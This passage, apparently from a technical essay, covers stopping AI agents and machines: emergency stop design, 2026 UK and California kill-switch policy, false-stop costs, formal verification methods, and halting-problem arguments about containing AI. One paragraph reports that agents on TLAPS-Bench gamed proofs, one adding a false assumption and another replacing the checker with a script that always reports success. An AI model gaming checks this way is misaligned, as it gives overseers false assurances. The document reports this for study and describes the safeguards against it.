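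Credentials can also determine how long a stop takes. Some services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Even if an operator ends the process in one second, anyone with a copy of a one-hour token can keep using it until it expires. The stop can therefore take up to an hour, unless the operator can make the services refuse the token or cut the network route to them.

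A specification should therefore define the stop by its effects. It could require that, within 60 seconds of the halt condition, the agent and everything it started can cause no new outside effects, and that a named person has a list of every effect still in progress. A requirement that the process has ended is easier to test but guarantees much less. Baheri and Wei's assumption about HALT holds only if the stop deals with all these remaining activities.

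The three stop categories have rough counterparts in software. Ending the process immediately resembles category 0. This requires little else to work, but it can interrupt a transfer after the money has left one account and before it has reached the other. Category 1 resembles having the software around the agent refuse new actions, finish or reverse the current transaction, and then end the process. Suspending the agent with its memory intact resembles category 2. This preserves evidence for an investigation, but someone could resume the agent by mistake. In every case, the surrounding software should carry out the stop, because a misbehaving agent may also mishandle the clean-up.

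An agent also needs more than one stopped state, because a restart may be allowed from "stopped with nothing pending" but should not be allowed from "stopped with effects pending". The *Gulf News* article recommends that staff check unfinished transactions, correct records and look for active scheduled work before a restart. It also recommends that the business decide, before any incident, who may stop the agent and who may approve its restart.

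### Official guidance in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved or intended. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice starts with how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it distinguishes between agents that only make suggestions or need approval to act and agents that act entirely alone, and calls for stronger controls as autonomy grows. The advice also warns organisations against relying on the model's built-in safety features.

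The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an autonomous agent's activity immediately when someone detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Because the first person to notice may work for another organisation, the NCSC also advises making it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent they are dealing with. Gulf News notes that the emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, which is close to defining the stop by its effects. An organisation still has to replace "immediately" with a number of seconds before anyone can test the stop.

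California has considered making shutdown a legal duty for developers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. One item was a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. The order neither defines the switch nor requires anyone to build one. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the four experts who advised the agency, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

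An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training, as well as the model and modified versions of it that the developer controlled, so it didn't cover copies that other people run on their own computers. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is the same concern as with a car that stops in a junction.

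The agency's recommendations would require developers to prepare verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

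UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would require officials to have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger has passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect in the meantime. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order. The proposal is not binding unless the legislature adopts it.

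The proposal includes a trigger, a limit on the response and a condition for release. Officials must weigh evidence and decide to act before a halt begins, so the halt is not deterministic in the sense used for machines. A developer would still need automatic stops for harms that develop within seconds.

### The cost of false stops

Even a very reliable trigger will cause false stops if it runs often enough. The expected number per day is the error rate of a single check multiplied by the number of checks per day. The cart checks for a heartbeat ten times a second, or 288,000 times in an eight-hour shift. If one heartbeat in 100,000 goes missing for harmless reasons, and the cart brakes whenever one is missing, it will make about three false stops per shift.

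If the cart waits 0.5 seconds before braking instead of 0.1, it travels an extra 0.8 m, and several heartbeats in a row must go missing to trigger a stop. The longer wait would almost eliminate these stops if the losses were independent, but in practice they come in clusters, because a cart behind a steel shelf may lose the signal for a full second. The engineer has to measure how long such gaps last, and may find that another antenna helps more than a longer wait.

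Stopping a software agent often takes up people's time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each making 200 tool calls a day, and a monitor checks every call. If the monitor wrongly stops one harmless call in 1,000, there will be about 200 false stops a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, more than six eight-hour workdays. If one call in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches them all, only two of the day's roughly 202 stops are justified. Reviewers who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may start approving restarts without checking.

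Giving people a short time to cancel an alarm can limit false stops. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so the activity should stop if nobody responds. The drawback is that the activity can continue for up to half an hour, long enough for an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds to make 180 calls.

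A trigger is worth its false stops if stopping costs less than the expected harm of continuing. If a stop costs C, and continuing costs H when the danger is real, then stopping is worthwhile when the probability of real danger, p, is greater than C/H. Suppose each stop in the company above costs $20 and each harmful call would cost $100,000. Stopping is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 5,000 is real, and about one in 100 is. Stopping all 1,000 agents would cost $20,000, so an alarm about a single call would have to be more than 20% likely to be real. A weak alarm can therefore justify stopping one agent while the rest keep working.

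## Checking that forbidden states cannot be reached

Before anyone relies on the cart's specification, an engineer has to check that no sequence of allowed transitions leads to a forbidden state. A supervisor from the synthesis algorithm passes this check by construction, but engineers also write guards by hand and change them later. The checks below use the version of the cart with the door lock and a single "stopped" value. This version has 16 states, four of them forbidden.

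### Searching state by state

The simplest check is a breadth-first search, the same round-by-round computation that found the heater's three reachable states. For the cart, each round adds one layer of states.

| Steps from the start | New states (cart, door, link) |
|---|---|
| 0 | parked, open, working |
| 1 | driving, open, working; parked, closed, working; parked, open, lost |
| 2 | braking, open, working; driving, open, lost; parked, closed, lost |
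| 3 | stopped, open, working; braking, open, lost |
| 4 | stopped, closed, working; stopped, open, lost |
| 5 | stopped, closed, lost |

The sixth round finds nothing new. The search has covered all 12 reachable states, and none of them is forbidden.

When a search finds a forbidden state, it also gives the path to that state, which engineers call a counterexample. Without the door lock, for example, the second round finds the path "start, door closes", which reveals the flaw in the hand-written start rule. Breadth-first search always finds a shortest path because it finishes each layer before it begins the next.

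A completed search establishes whether a forbidden state can be reached, but only in the instance that the engineer set up. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a specification of the MongoDB database that let one transaction read through two routers with different timestamps. Model checking had missed the error because the instance it checked had only one router.

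### State explosion

Each added cart multiplies the number of states by eight, so a model of n carts sharing one door has 2 × 8ⁿ states. That is 16 states for one cart, 1,024 for three and about 2.1 billion for ten.

The lock rules out some of these states. The carts can be in any combination of states when the door is open, but every cart must be parked or stopped when it is closed. That leaves 8ⁿ + 4ⁿ reachable states, or about 1.07 billion for ten carts. A program that examines a million states per second would need about 18 minutes for ten carts and more than 36,000 years for twenty.

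### Searching with formulas

A symbolic search stores a formula that describes a whole set of states instead of listing each state. For example, the cart's 12 reachable states are exactly those in which the door is open or the cart is parked or stopped.

A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. For ten carts, 11 questions describe all 1.07 billion reachable states. The first question is whether the door is open. If it is, the state belongs to the set. If not, the other ten questions check whether each cart is moving, and any moving cart excludes the state.

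In each round, the checker computes a single formula for all the states one transition away from the current set and adds those states to the set. It stops when the set's formula no longer changes. For the ten carts, this takes 42 rounds. The most distant state, with every cart stopped, every link lost and the door closed, is 41 transitions from the start, and the checker needs one more round to find that the formula no longer changes.

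This method gives as definite an answer as an explicit search, but the diagram can itself become too large. Its size often depends on the order of the questions. To test whether two binary numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between matching digits grows in proportion to their length, while one that checks the whole first number before the second grows exponentially. For the middle digit of a product, the diagram grows exponentially whatever the order. Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues use these diagrams in *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (2025) to compute supervisors for industrial machines with too many states to list. They report that complex models still need faster methods.

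*Bounded model checking* asks only whether a forbidden state lies within k steps of the start. The program makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment, s₀ to sₖ, and builds the formula

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

Here I means "is a starting state", T means "is an allowed transition" and B means "is forbidden". A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any solution is a counterexample. For the cart without a lock, the formula has no solution at k = 1 but has one at k = 2.

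With the lock, the formula has no solution for any k. The check at k = 5 is a proof here because the table shows that every reachable state is within five steps of the start. For a large system, this distance is usually unknown, so a check that finds nothing shows only that the first k steps are safe. The formula also gets longer with k, so errors many steps from the start may be too far away for the check to find. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) met this problem with a small processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. The shortest path to an error could be close to 100 clock cycles long, and bounded checks often failed to find it.

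### Proof by induction

A proof by induction uses a statement, called an *inductive invariant*, that excludes the forbidden states, is true at the start, and stays true under every allowed transition. This avoids a search through the reachable states. For the cart, the invariant is "if the cart is driving or braking, the door is open". It is true at the start because the cart starts parked, and each event preserves it.

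| Event | Why the statement stays true |
|---|---|
| Start | The guard requires an open door |
| Brake | The cart was driving, so the door was already open |
| Come to rest, reset | The cart is then stopped or parked |
| Door closes | The lock permits this only when the cart is parked or stopped |
| Door opens | The door is then open |
| Link fails or returns | Neither the cart nor the door changes |

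The argument is just as short for a thousand carts, provided that the door can close only when all of them are parked or stopped. Some design methods are built around such arguments. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025) describes Event-B, a modelling language in which a tool generates the statements that the designer has to prove about each event. Whenever the designer adds detail, the tool generates more statements to prove, so that the safety properties carry over to the detailed model.

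A statement can be true in every reachable state and still not be inductive. For example, "the cart never brakes while the door is closed" is true when the cart is driving with the door closed, but the next brake command makes it false. The driving state is called a *counterexample to induction*. The real cart never reaches it, but the proof has to cover every state that satisfies the statement, reachable or not. A failed induction proof therefore doesn't show whether the system is unsafe or the statement is too weak.

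*k-induction* checks that the first k states of every run satisfy the statement, and that any k consecutive states that satisfy it lead only to another that does. On the cart this fails for every k. The cart cannot begin driving with the door closed, but the proof can assume a state in which it is already doing so. The link can then fail and return forever while the cart keeps driving, so the sequence of states can be as long as needed. The usual remedy is to require all the states in the sequence to be different. Only two states have the cart driving with the door closed, one for each link value, so the proof then succeeds at k = 3. With this requirement, k-induction can in principle settle any finite system, but k may have to be enormous. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a k-induction checker solved 68 of 133 small C programs with loops.

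### IC3

The algorithm IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, looks for the missing facts itself. It keeps a series of sets called frames. Frame Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach within i steps, and usually some that it cannot reach. For "the cart never brakes while the door is closed", IC3 can proceed like this:

1. F₀ contains only the starting state. F₁ contains every state that satisfies the statement.
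2. A solver looks for a state in F₁ that is one step from a violation. It finds the cart driving, the door closed and the link working.
3. No state in F₀ leads to this state, so IC3 removes it from F₁. If one did, IC3 would have found a real counterexample.
4. IC3 tries to remove similar states at the same time. The same argument works when the link is lost, so it removes every state in which the cart is driving with the door closed. It cannot go further and remove all driving states, because the cart can start in one step.
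5. No state in F₁ is now one step from a violation. IC3 creates F₂ and finds that the new fact holds there too. The two frames are equal, so they form an inductive invariant.

The result is the invariant from the previous section. In longer systems, a suspicious state may have predecessors in the earlier frame, which IC3 tries to remove first. Each solver query covers a single step, which avoids the long formulas of bounded checking.

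IC3 does badly when the invariant has no short description in terms of individual bits. Su and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders, as (a + b) + c and (a + c) + b. The results are always equal, and the proof needs only to show that the intermediate values have equal sums. This can be written in one line of arithmetic, but standard IC3 has to express it as conditions on single bits, and the number of conditions grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, 46 of the cases were not solved by any checker.

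### Making the model smaller

For ten carts, three reductions in succession shrink the model from about 2.1 billion states to 22.

| Reduction | What remains | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | Motion and link of each cart, and the door | 2,147,483,648 |
| Cone of influence | Motion of each cart, and the door | 2,097,152 |
| Abstraction | Whether each cart is moving, and the door | 2,048 |
| Symmetry | How many carts are moving, and the door | 22 |

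The *cone of influence* consists of the variables in the property and all the variables that directly or indirectly affect them. No guard in this model depends on the radio link, so the checker can drop it. If the designer adds a rule that a lost link triggers the brake, the link becomes part of the cone and the checker has to keep it.

Abstraction then merges driving with braking, and parked with stopped, because the differences within each pair don't affect whether the property holds. Which states should be merged depends on the property. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that write models of existing software. For a program that stores data in a hash table, their model tracks each slot, since an entry could get lost there, but leaves out the hash function because no invariant depends on it.

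Symmetry allows the checker to count carts instead of tracking each one, but only if the carts are interchangeable. They are not if, say, one has priority at the door.

*Partial-order reduction* lets a checker explore fewer states when events do not affect each other. The links of ten carts can fail in 3,628,800 different orders, which pass through 1,024 combinations of working and failed links and all end in the same state. If the property does not depend on the intermediate combinations, the checker can follow a single order, which visits 11 states. It still has to try both orders for a cart starting and the door closing, because each event can prevent the other.

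In compositional checking, the engineer proves that each component, taken alone, preserves a shared invariant, which avoids building the combined model. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* for control software in which a scheduler runs many copies of a few types of component, with examples from railways and embedded systems. They check each procedure separately against an invariant that the engineer supplies. The proof covers every permitted configuration, however many components it has, so engineers need to check only that a particular installation's configuration is permitted.

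### Backward search and approximation

A search can also work backwards from the forbidden states, as the synthesis algorithm does, but it follows every allowed transition. With the lock, the only states that lead to the cart's forbidden states are also forbidden, so the search ends after one round, compared with six for the forward search. Without the lock, the backward search reaches the starting state in two steps. But a backward search may spend most of its time on states that the system never reaches.

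Backward search can also show where to change a design. In *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models*, Neogi (2002) works back from a hypothetical hazard to critical states, which can lead to the hazard but also have a low-risk next state. For the cart without a lock, "parked with the door open" is such a state, since the cart can either start or stay parked. Neogi tested the method on a model of an aircraft's altitude switch.

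Many checkers do not compute the reachable set exactly. A sound abstraction gives an *over-approximation*, which contains every reachable state and possibly others, so a forbidden state in it may be a false alarm. IC3's frames are also over-approximations. An *under-approximation* contains only reachable states, so every alarm is real, but it may miss errors. Bounded model checking is the usual example.

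Suppose an engineer simplifies the model so that the door lock can release at any time. The checker will report that the door can close on a moving cart. When the engineer replays this path on the detailed model, the lock prevents the second step, so the alarm is false and the engineer has to put the lock's guard back into the simplified model. Some checkers automate this cycle of checking, replaying and refining.

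### What an algorithm can decide

The time needed to find all reachable states of a finite system is proportional to the size of its state graph. But engineers usually describe the system with variables and guards, and this description can be exponentially shorter than the graph. Relative to the length of the description, reachability is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that limit. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

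If a system has infinitely many states, there may be no algorithm that decides whether it can reach a forbidden one. One example is a finite program with two counters, each of which can hold any whole number from zero upwards. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such a program can carry out any computation a computer can. One counter can store several numbers as exponents, for instance a and b in 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. To increase a by one, the program doubles this counter, using the second counter as scratch space. An algorithm that decided whether any such program can reach its final state would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

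Reachability is decidable for systems with a single counter and for ordinary Petri nets, which can have any number of counters but cannot test for zero. For Petri nets, the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Two 64-bit counters in a real computer form a finite system, but it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of values. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but an engineer may still find an inductive invariant for a particular one.

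### Language models that propose invariants

Finding an invariant usually takes insight, while checking a proposed one is more mechanical. This suits large language models, whose suggestions are often good but not reliable. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model proposes invariants for a loop in a program and a solver checks whether each is inductive. Rejected invariants go back to the model for another attempt, so a wrong suggestion takes extra time but cannot produce a false proof.

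An invariant suggested by a model may be correct but of little use to the checker. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that must never set x to 700. The invariant "x is positive" is true but does not help, while "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" rules out 700, which is divisible by 7. They tested nine models on 866 programs. The best, GPT-5.2, produced invariants that the checker verified for 710 of them. But with a time limit of 60 seconds, these invariants helped the checker solve only 21 programs that it could not solve alone, and with 500 seconds only one.

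The results for hardware are better, although they also depend on what the models are compared with. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) used six models to propose facts about circuit designs. At least one model succeeded on 98 of 109 tasks, and the best single model solved 94. The system also solved 27 of 31 tasks selected because they were hard for at least one of three leading checkers. However, for 30 of the 31, at least one of the three checkers found a proof within an hour, so the models mostly matched what a combination of existing tools could do.

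Su and colleagues ran a harder test, using only the 76 of 222 checks on three processor designs that none of their three conventional checkers could prove within five hours. Their system, in which a language model proposes additional facts, proved all 43 of these checks for two of the processors, though it proved one check after the time limit. It proved none of the 33 for the third processor, which works one bit at a time.

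For protocols that coordinate several computers, how the task is divided matters as much as the model. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for complete invariants, returned any counterexample, and let it try again. This solved 23 of 29 protocols. The model failed after 44 attempts on a protocol that makes several computers agree to commit or cancel a transaction, because a counterexample to a long list of conditions does not show which condition is wrong. When IC3 instead gave the model a few bad states at a time to exclude, the system solved all 29 protocols, and the transaction protocol took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, solved 27 with the same procedure.

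Complete proofs about real systems are harder still. In TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues gave AI agents specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems as state machines, and asked for proofs that a program could check. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties in at least one of three attempts. One property concerned etcd, a database whose servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and required that no two servers lead in the same term. This property is not inductive by itself, so the proof adds that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a voter, so a term cannot have two different leaders.

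Most failures in TLAPS-Bench were incomplete proofs, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. For ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates servers, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs but proved neither of two properties about leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and messages of support still in transit as the same kind of claim, which let one argument cover many events.

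Some agents also cheated. One added a false statement as an assumption, which makes any claim provable, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The guarantee that a wrong suggestion cannot produce a false proof therefore holds only if the agent cannot change the specification or the checker. Cheng and colleagues make the specification read-only and repeat the final check on a clean copy of the tools.

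### Language models that write the specification

No checker can confirm that a specification describes the intended system. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave models English descriptions of 100 systems to specify in TLA+. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ in 87% of cases, but only 16% of its specifications passed the model checker. Many failed because they used different names from the test's configuration file, and the pass rate rose to 26% when the prompt supplied the names. Even a pass could mean little, because of 30 passing specifications from three leading models, nine never left their starting state and another nine checked only that variables had the right type.

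Newer models do better, although the test sets differ. In *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 28% on 111 tasks and GPT-5 scored 9%. To test whether the models were recalling published specifications, the researchers replaced the names in each task with random ones, and Opus 4.8's score fell to 18%. Most of the drop occurred because the grading required names that the descriptions never mentioned. When the researchers compared behaviour instead, the drop was about three points.

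*SysMoBench* (2025) found that language models could describe small systems in TLA+ but struggled with large ones. Agents achieve much more when they can test their TLA+ models against running software. Specula, which used Claude Opus 4.8 by default, has agents record what the real program does and correct the model until it allows the same behaviour. A model checker then looks for violations, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the program. Across 48 open-source systems, the agents found and reproduced 249 bugs. The team reported 89 of them to developers, who had confirmed 68 by July 2026. Reproducing a bug confirms that the violation is real, but there is no similar way to confirm the result when the checker finds no violation, and the model may have left out behaviour that would cause one.

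## Checking that the system always stops in time

The specification also requires the cart to stop after a trigger such as a lost radio link. A search for forbidden states cannot show that the cart ever stops, because a cart that drives around the warehouse forever, always through open doors, passes every check so far.

### Possible and inevitable stops

Engineers often write such requirements in computation tree logic, which puts a pair of letters before each condition. A means "on every path" and E "on some path", while G means "at every moment" and F "at some moment". Two formulas separate a stop that is possible from a stop that is certain:

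- AG EF stop: from every reachable state, some path leads to a stop.
- AG (trigger → AF stop): whenever the trigger is true, every path from there leads to a stop.

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm that checks any formula of this logic in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the state graph.

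For the cart with the door lock, "stop" means parked or stopped, and the trigger is a lost link. Eight of the 12 reachable states are stop states. To find the states from which a stop is possible, the checker starts with these eight and repeatedly adds every state that has at least one transition into the set. This adds the two braking states and then the two driving states. The set then contains all 12 reachable states, so AG EF stop (a stop is possible from every reachable state) is true.

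The checker finds the states from which a stop is inevitable by starting with the stopped states and adding a state only if all its transitions lead into the set. It never adds a moving state, because the link can always fail or return while the cart keeps moving. AG (trigger → AF stop) is therefore false. The counterexample is a loop in which the link fails and returns forever and the controller never brakes. For example, a cart that shuttles past a steel shelf could lose and regain contact for as long as it drives.

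The obvious repair is for the supervisor to brake when the link fails. The supervisor cannot keep the link from returning, so the specification also has to record the failure. The first loss sets a latch, and while the latch is set, the supervisor applies the brake whether or not the link is working. The cart can no longer keep driving, but the formula is still false. The model does not require a braking cart to come to rest, so the link can fail and return forever while the cart brakes.

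### Fairness assumptions

A model may allow runs in which a cart brakes forever, though no real cart does. A *fairness assumption* excludes such runs by limiting the check to runs in which certain events are not postponed forever. Katoen (2019) distinguishes three strengths of fairness in *Model Checking Lecture #14*.

| Assumption | What it requires of an event | Example on the cart |
|---|---|---|
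| Weak | If it stays possible from some moment on, it happens again and again | A braking cart comes to rest |
| Strong | If it becomes possible again and again, it happens again and again | A remote stop command gets through a link that keeps returning |
| Unconditional | It happens again and again | The cart keeps making new trips |

The remote stop command needs strong fairness because it can get through only while the link works. If the link keeps failing, the command never stays possible indefinitely, so weak fairness doesn't guarantee that it will ever get through.

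The cart with the forced brake satisfies the formula under weak fairness for coming to rest. We don't also assume weak fairness for the brake command, because that would mean assuming that the controller eventually decides to brake, and the specification is meant to assume nothing about the controller. With that extra assumption, the formula would be true even without the forced brake, since a driving cart can brake at any time. Fairness for coming to rest is an assumption about springs and friction, which an engineer can test.

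Clarke and colleagues needed a fairness assumption to verify a protocol that resends each message until an acknowledgement arrives. In their 251-state model, all three requirements were false because the channel could lose every copy of a message. The requirements became true when the check covered only runs that return to the initial state infinitely often. This result is useful for a noisy network, but not for one whose cable has been cut. Katoen points out that a verdict of "true" is inconclusive if the assumption is so strong that it excludes realistic runs.

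Fairness also cannot provide a deadline. Under the fairness assumption, the cart eventually stops, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. A deadline is a safety property, and Katoen's lecture includes the theorem that fairness does not change which safety properties hold, provided that every finite run can continue as a fair one.

### Ranking functions

To prove that a system stops by a deadline, an engineer needs a number that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. A *ranking function* assigns such a number to each state. The survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the method to Alan Turing in 1948 and credits Robert Floyd with popularising it in 1967.

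Suppose the cart's brakes take up to 0.3 seconds to bite and then slow it by at least 1.5 m/s every second. In ticks of 0.1 seconds, this is up to three ticks of delay, followed by a loss of at least 0.15 m/s per tick. A suitable ranking function is

f = remaining ticks of delay + (speed ÷ 0.15, rounded up).

At 2 m/s, f starts at 3 + 14 = 17. Every tick lowers f by at least one until the cart is at rest, so the cart stops within 17 ticks, or 1.7 seconds. The link does not appear in f, so a flickering link cannot delay the stop.

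The rounding matters because a quantity that can take any fractional value might keep falling forever without reaching zero, as a speed does if it halves with every tick.

Proving that a program stops sometimes requires more than one quantity. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that runs while x is positive and, in each round, subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −3, x first rises to 11, and the loop ends after nine rounds. No formula of the form ax + by + c works as a ranking function for this loop, so the proof uses two phases. First −y falls until y is positive, and from then on x falls.

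Every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, so a method that always found one would decide whether any given program terminates, which is impossible. Practical methods therefore search only certain classes of functions. Li and colleagues have a language model propose the function and a checker test it, as with invariants. The model fills marked gaps in the program, and the checker also confirms that the model changed nothing else.

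This method found verified ranking functions for 333 of 358 C programs that terminate. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 software verification competition, solved 311, and the two together solved 346. The method handles programs with a single loop and ignores integer overflow, which can change whether a loop ends on a real computer.

### Timed automata

Counting ticks suits a controller that acts at fixed intervals. For events that can happen at any moment, engineers use a *timed automaton*, a state machine with clocks that measure continuous time. All clocks advance at the same rate, and a transition can reset a clock to zero or compare it with a constant. A state can also have a deadline by which the system must leave it.

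For the cart, a clock starts when the loss of the link sets the latch. The cart must leave the driving state within 0.3 seconds of the clock starting and the braking state within 1.7 seconds. The requirement becomes AG (trigger → AF≤1.7 stop), where the subscript is the deadline in seconds.

A clock can take infinitely many values, but most differences between them don't affect which transitions are possible. If the model measures time in tenths of a second and its largest constant is 17, the same transitions are possible at 4.2 as at 4.8. This leaves 36 classes of values: each whole number from 0 to 17, each of the 17 gaps between them, and everything above 17. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata in the early 1990s, extended this idea to several clocks and proved that reachability is decidable. The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

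Timed models can go wrong in ways that untimed models cannot:

- If every new loss of the link restarts the clock, a flickering link postpones the deadline forever. The clock has to start at the first loss and ignore the others.
- If the designer enters a limit of 1.7 seconds for a cart that needs at least two, the model reaches a point where the cart may neither keep braking nor come to rest. No run continues past that point, so the cart never misses the deadline in the model. Engineers call this a timelock and check for it separately.
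- The link could fail and return at ever shorter intervals, after half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Infinitely many events then fit into one second, and the run never reaches the deadline. Requiring a minimum time between events excludes such runs.

### Recovery within k steps

Some systems cannot guarantee that they will meet any deadline, because their surroundings can always interfere. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2004) defines a weaker guarantee for these systems. A control rule *k-maintains* a set of good states if it can return the system to that set within k of its own steps, provided that nothing interferes during those steps. This must hold from every state that the rule and outside events can together produce.

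In one example, an agent moves items from one buffer to another and processes them there. Each buffer holds up to three items, and new items can arrive in the first at any time. No rule can guarantee that the first buffer will ever be empty, because items may arrive faster than the agent moves them. But if no new items arrive for a while, three processing steps and three moves are enough to empty it, even if both buffers start full. An empty first buffer is therefore 6-maintainable.

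For the cart, let the good states be those in which it is at rest or driving with a working link. If braking and coming to rest count as the cart's own steps, a rule that brakes after the link is lost 2-maintains these states. But each change in the link is interference and restarts the count, so a flickering link voids the guarantee. This guarantee is reasonable for an agent that keeps a queue short, but too weak for an emergency stop. For an emergency stop, the designer has to ensure that outside events cannot interrupt the steps that lead to it, for instance by putting the brake on a circuit that does not depend on the radio.

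Baral and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds such a rule, if one exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. If the states are described by variables rather than listed one by one, the problem can take exponential time.

### What the halting problem rules out

An AI agent can write and run arbitrary programs, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this to argue that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Their proof has four steps:

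1. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem generalises this. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they set it aside because a superintelligence would run unrestricted programs and take the state of the world as its input.

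The theorem rules out an algorithm that answers correctly for every program, but an algorithm can still be right whenever it answers if it sometimes gives no answer. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) proposes this for termination checkers, which may return "unknown". A control system can refuse to run any program that gets this result. Alfonseca and colleagues require the control system to allow every harmless program, but in a real system it can be acceptable to block some of them.

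As with reachability, proofs about particular programs remain possible. To illustrate the difficulty, Alfonseca and colleagues mention some tiny programs, about 40 five-state Turing machines, that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state machines run forever, using a computer-checked proof.

A supervisor that only has to stop a program does not need to predict what the program will do. If a timer cuts the power to the cart's motor and releases a spring brake, the cart stops whether or not the control program would ever have halted. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, the switch that cuts the power can still be predictable.

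### Systems that have to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the argument from Rice's theorem and propose building AI systems that always halt. The software that runs a language model already ends each answer after a fixed number of steps if the model has not ended it first. An agent that calls the model in a loop loses this guarantee, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, like the step limits in some agent software, that forces the whole system into a terminal state that no input can make it leave.

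They also suggest running a second program, a judge, on every output and replacing any output it rejects with one known to be acceptable. This requires the system to halt, because the judge cannot check an output that the system never produces.

Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too. This is true only if a fixed limit on the number of steps applies to all inputs. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and print "bad" if T has finished by then and "good" otherwise. It halts on every input, but it prints "bad" for some n if and only if T eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs ever print "bad". With a fixed limit, a program can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

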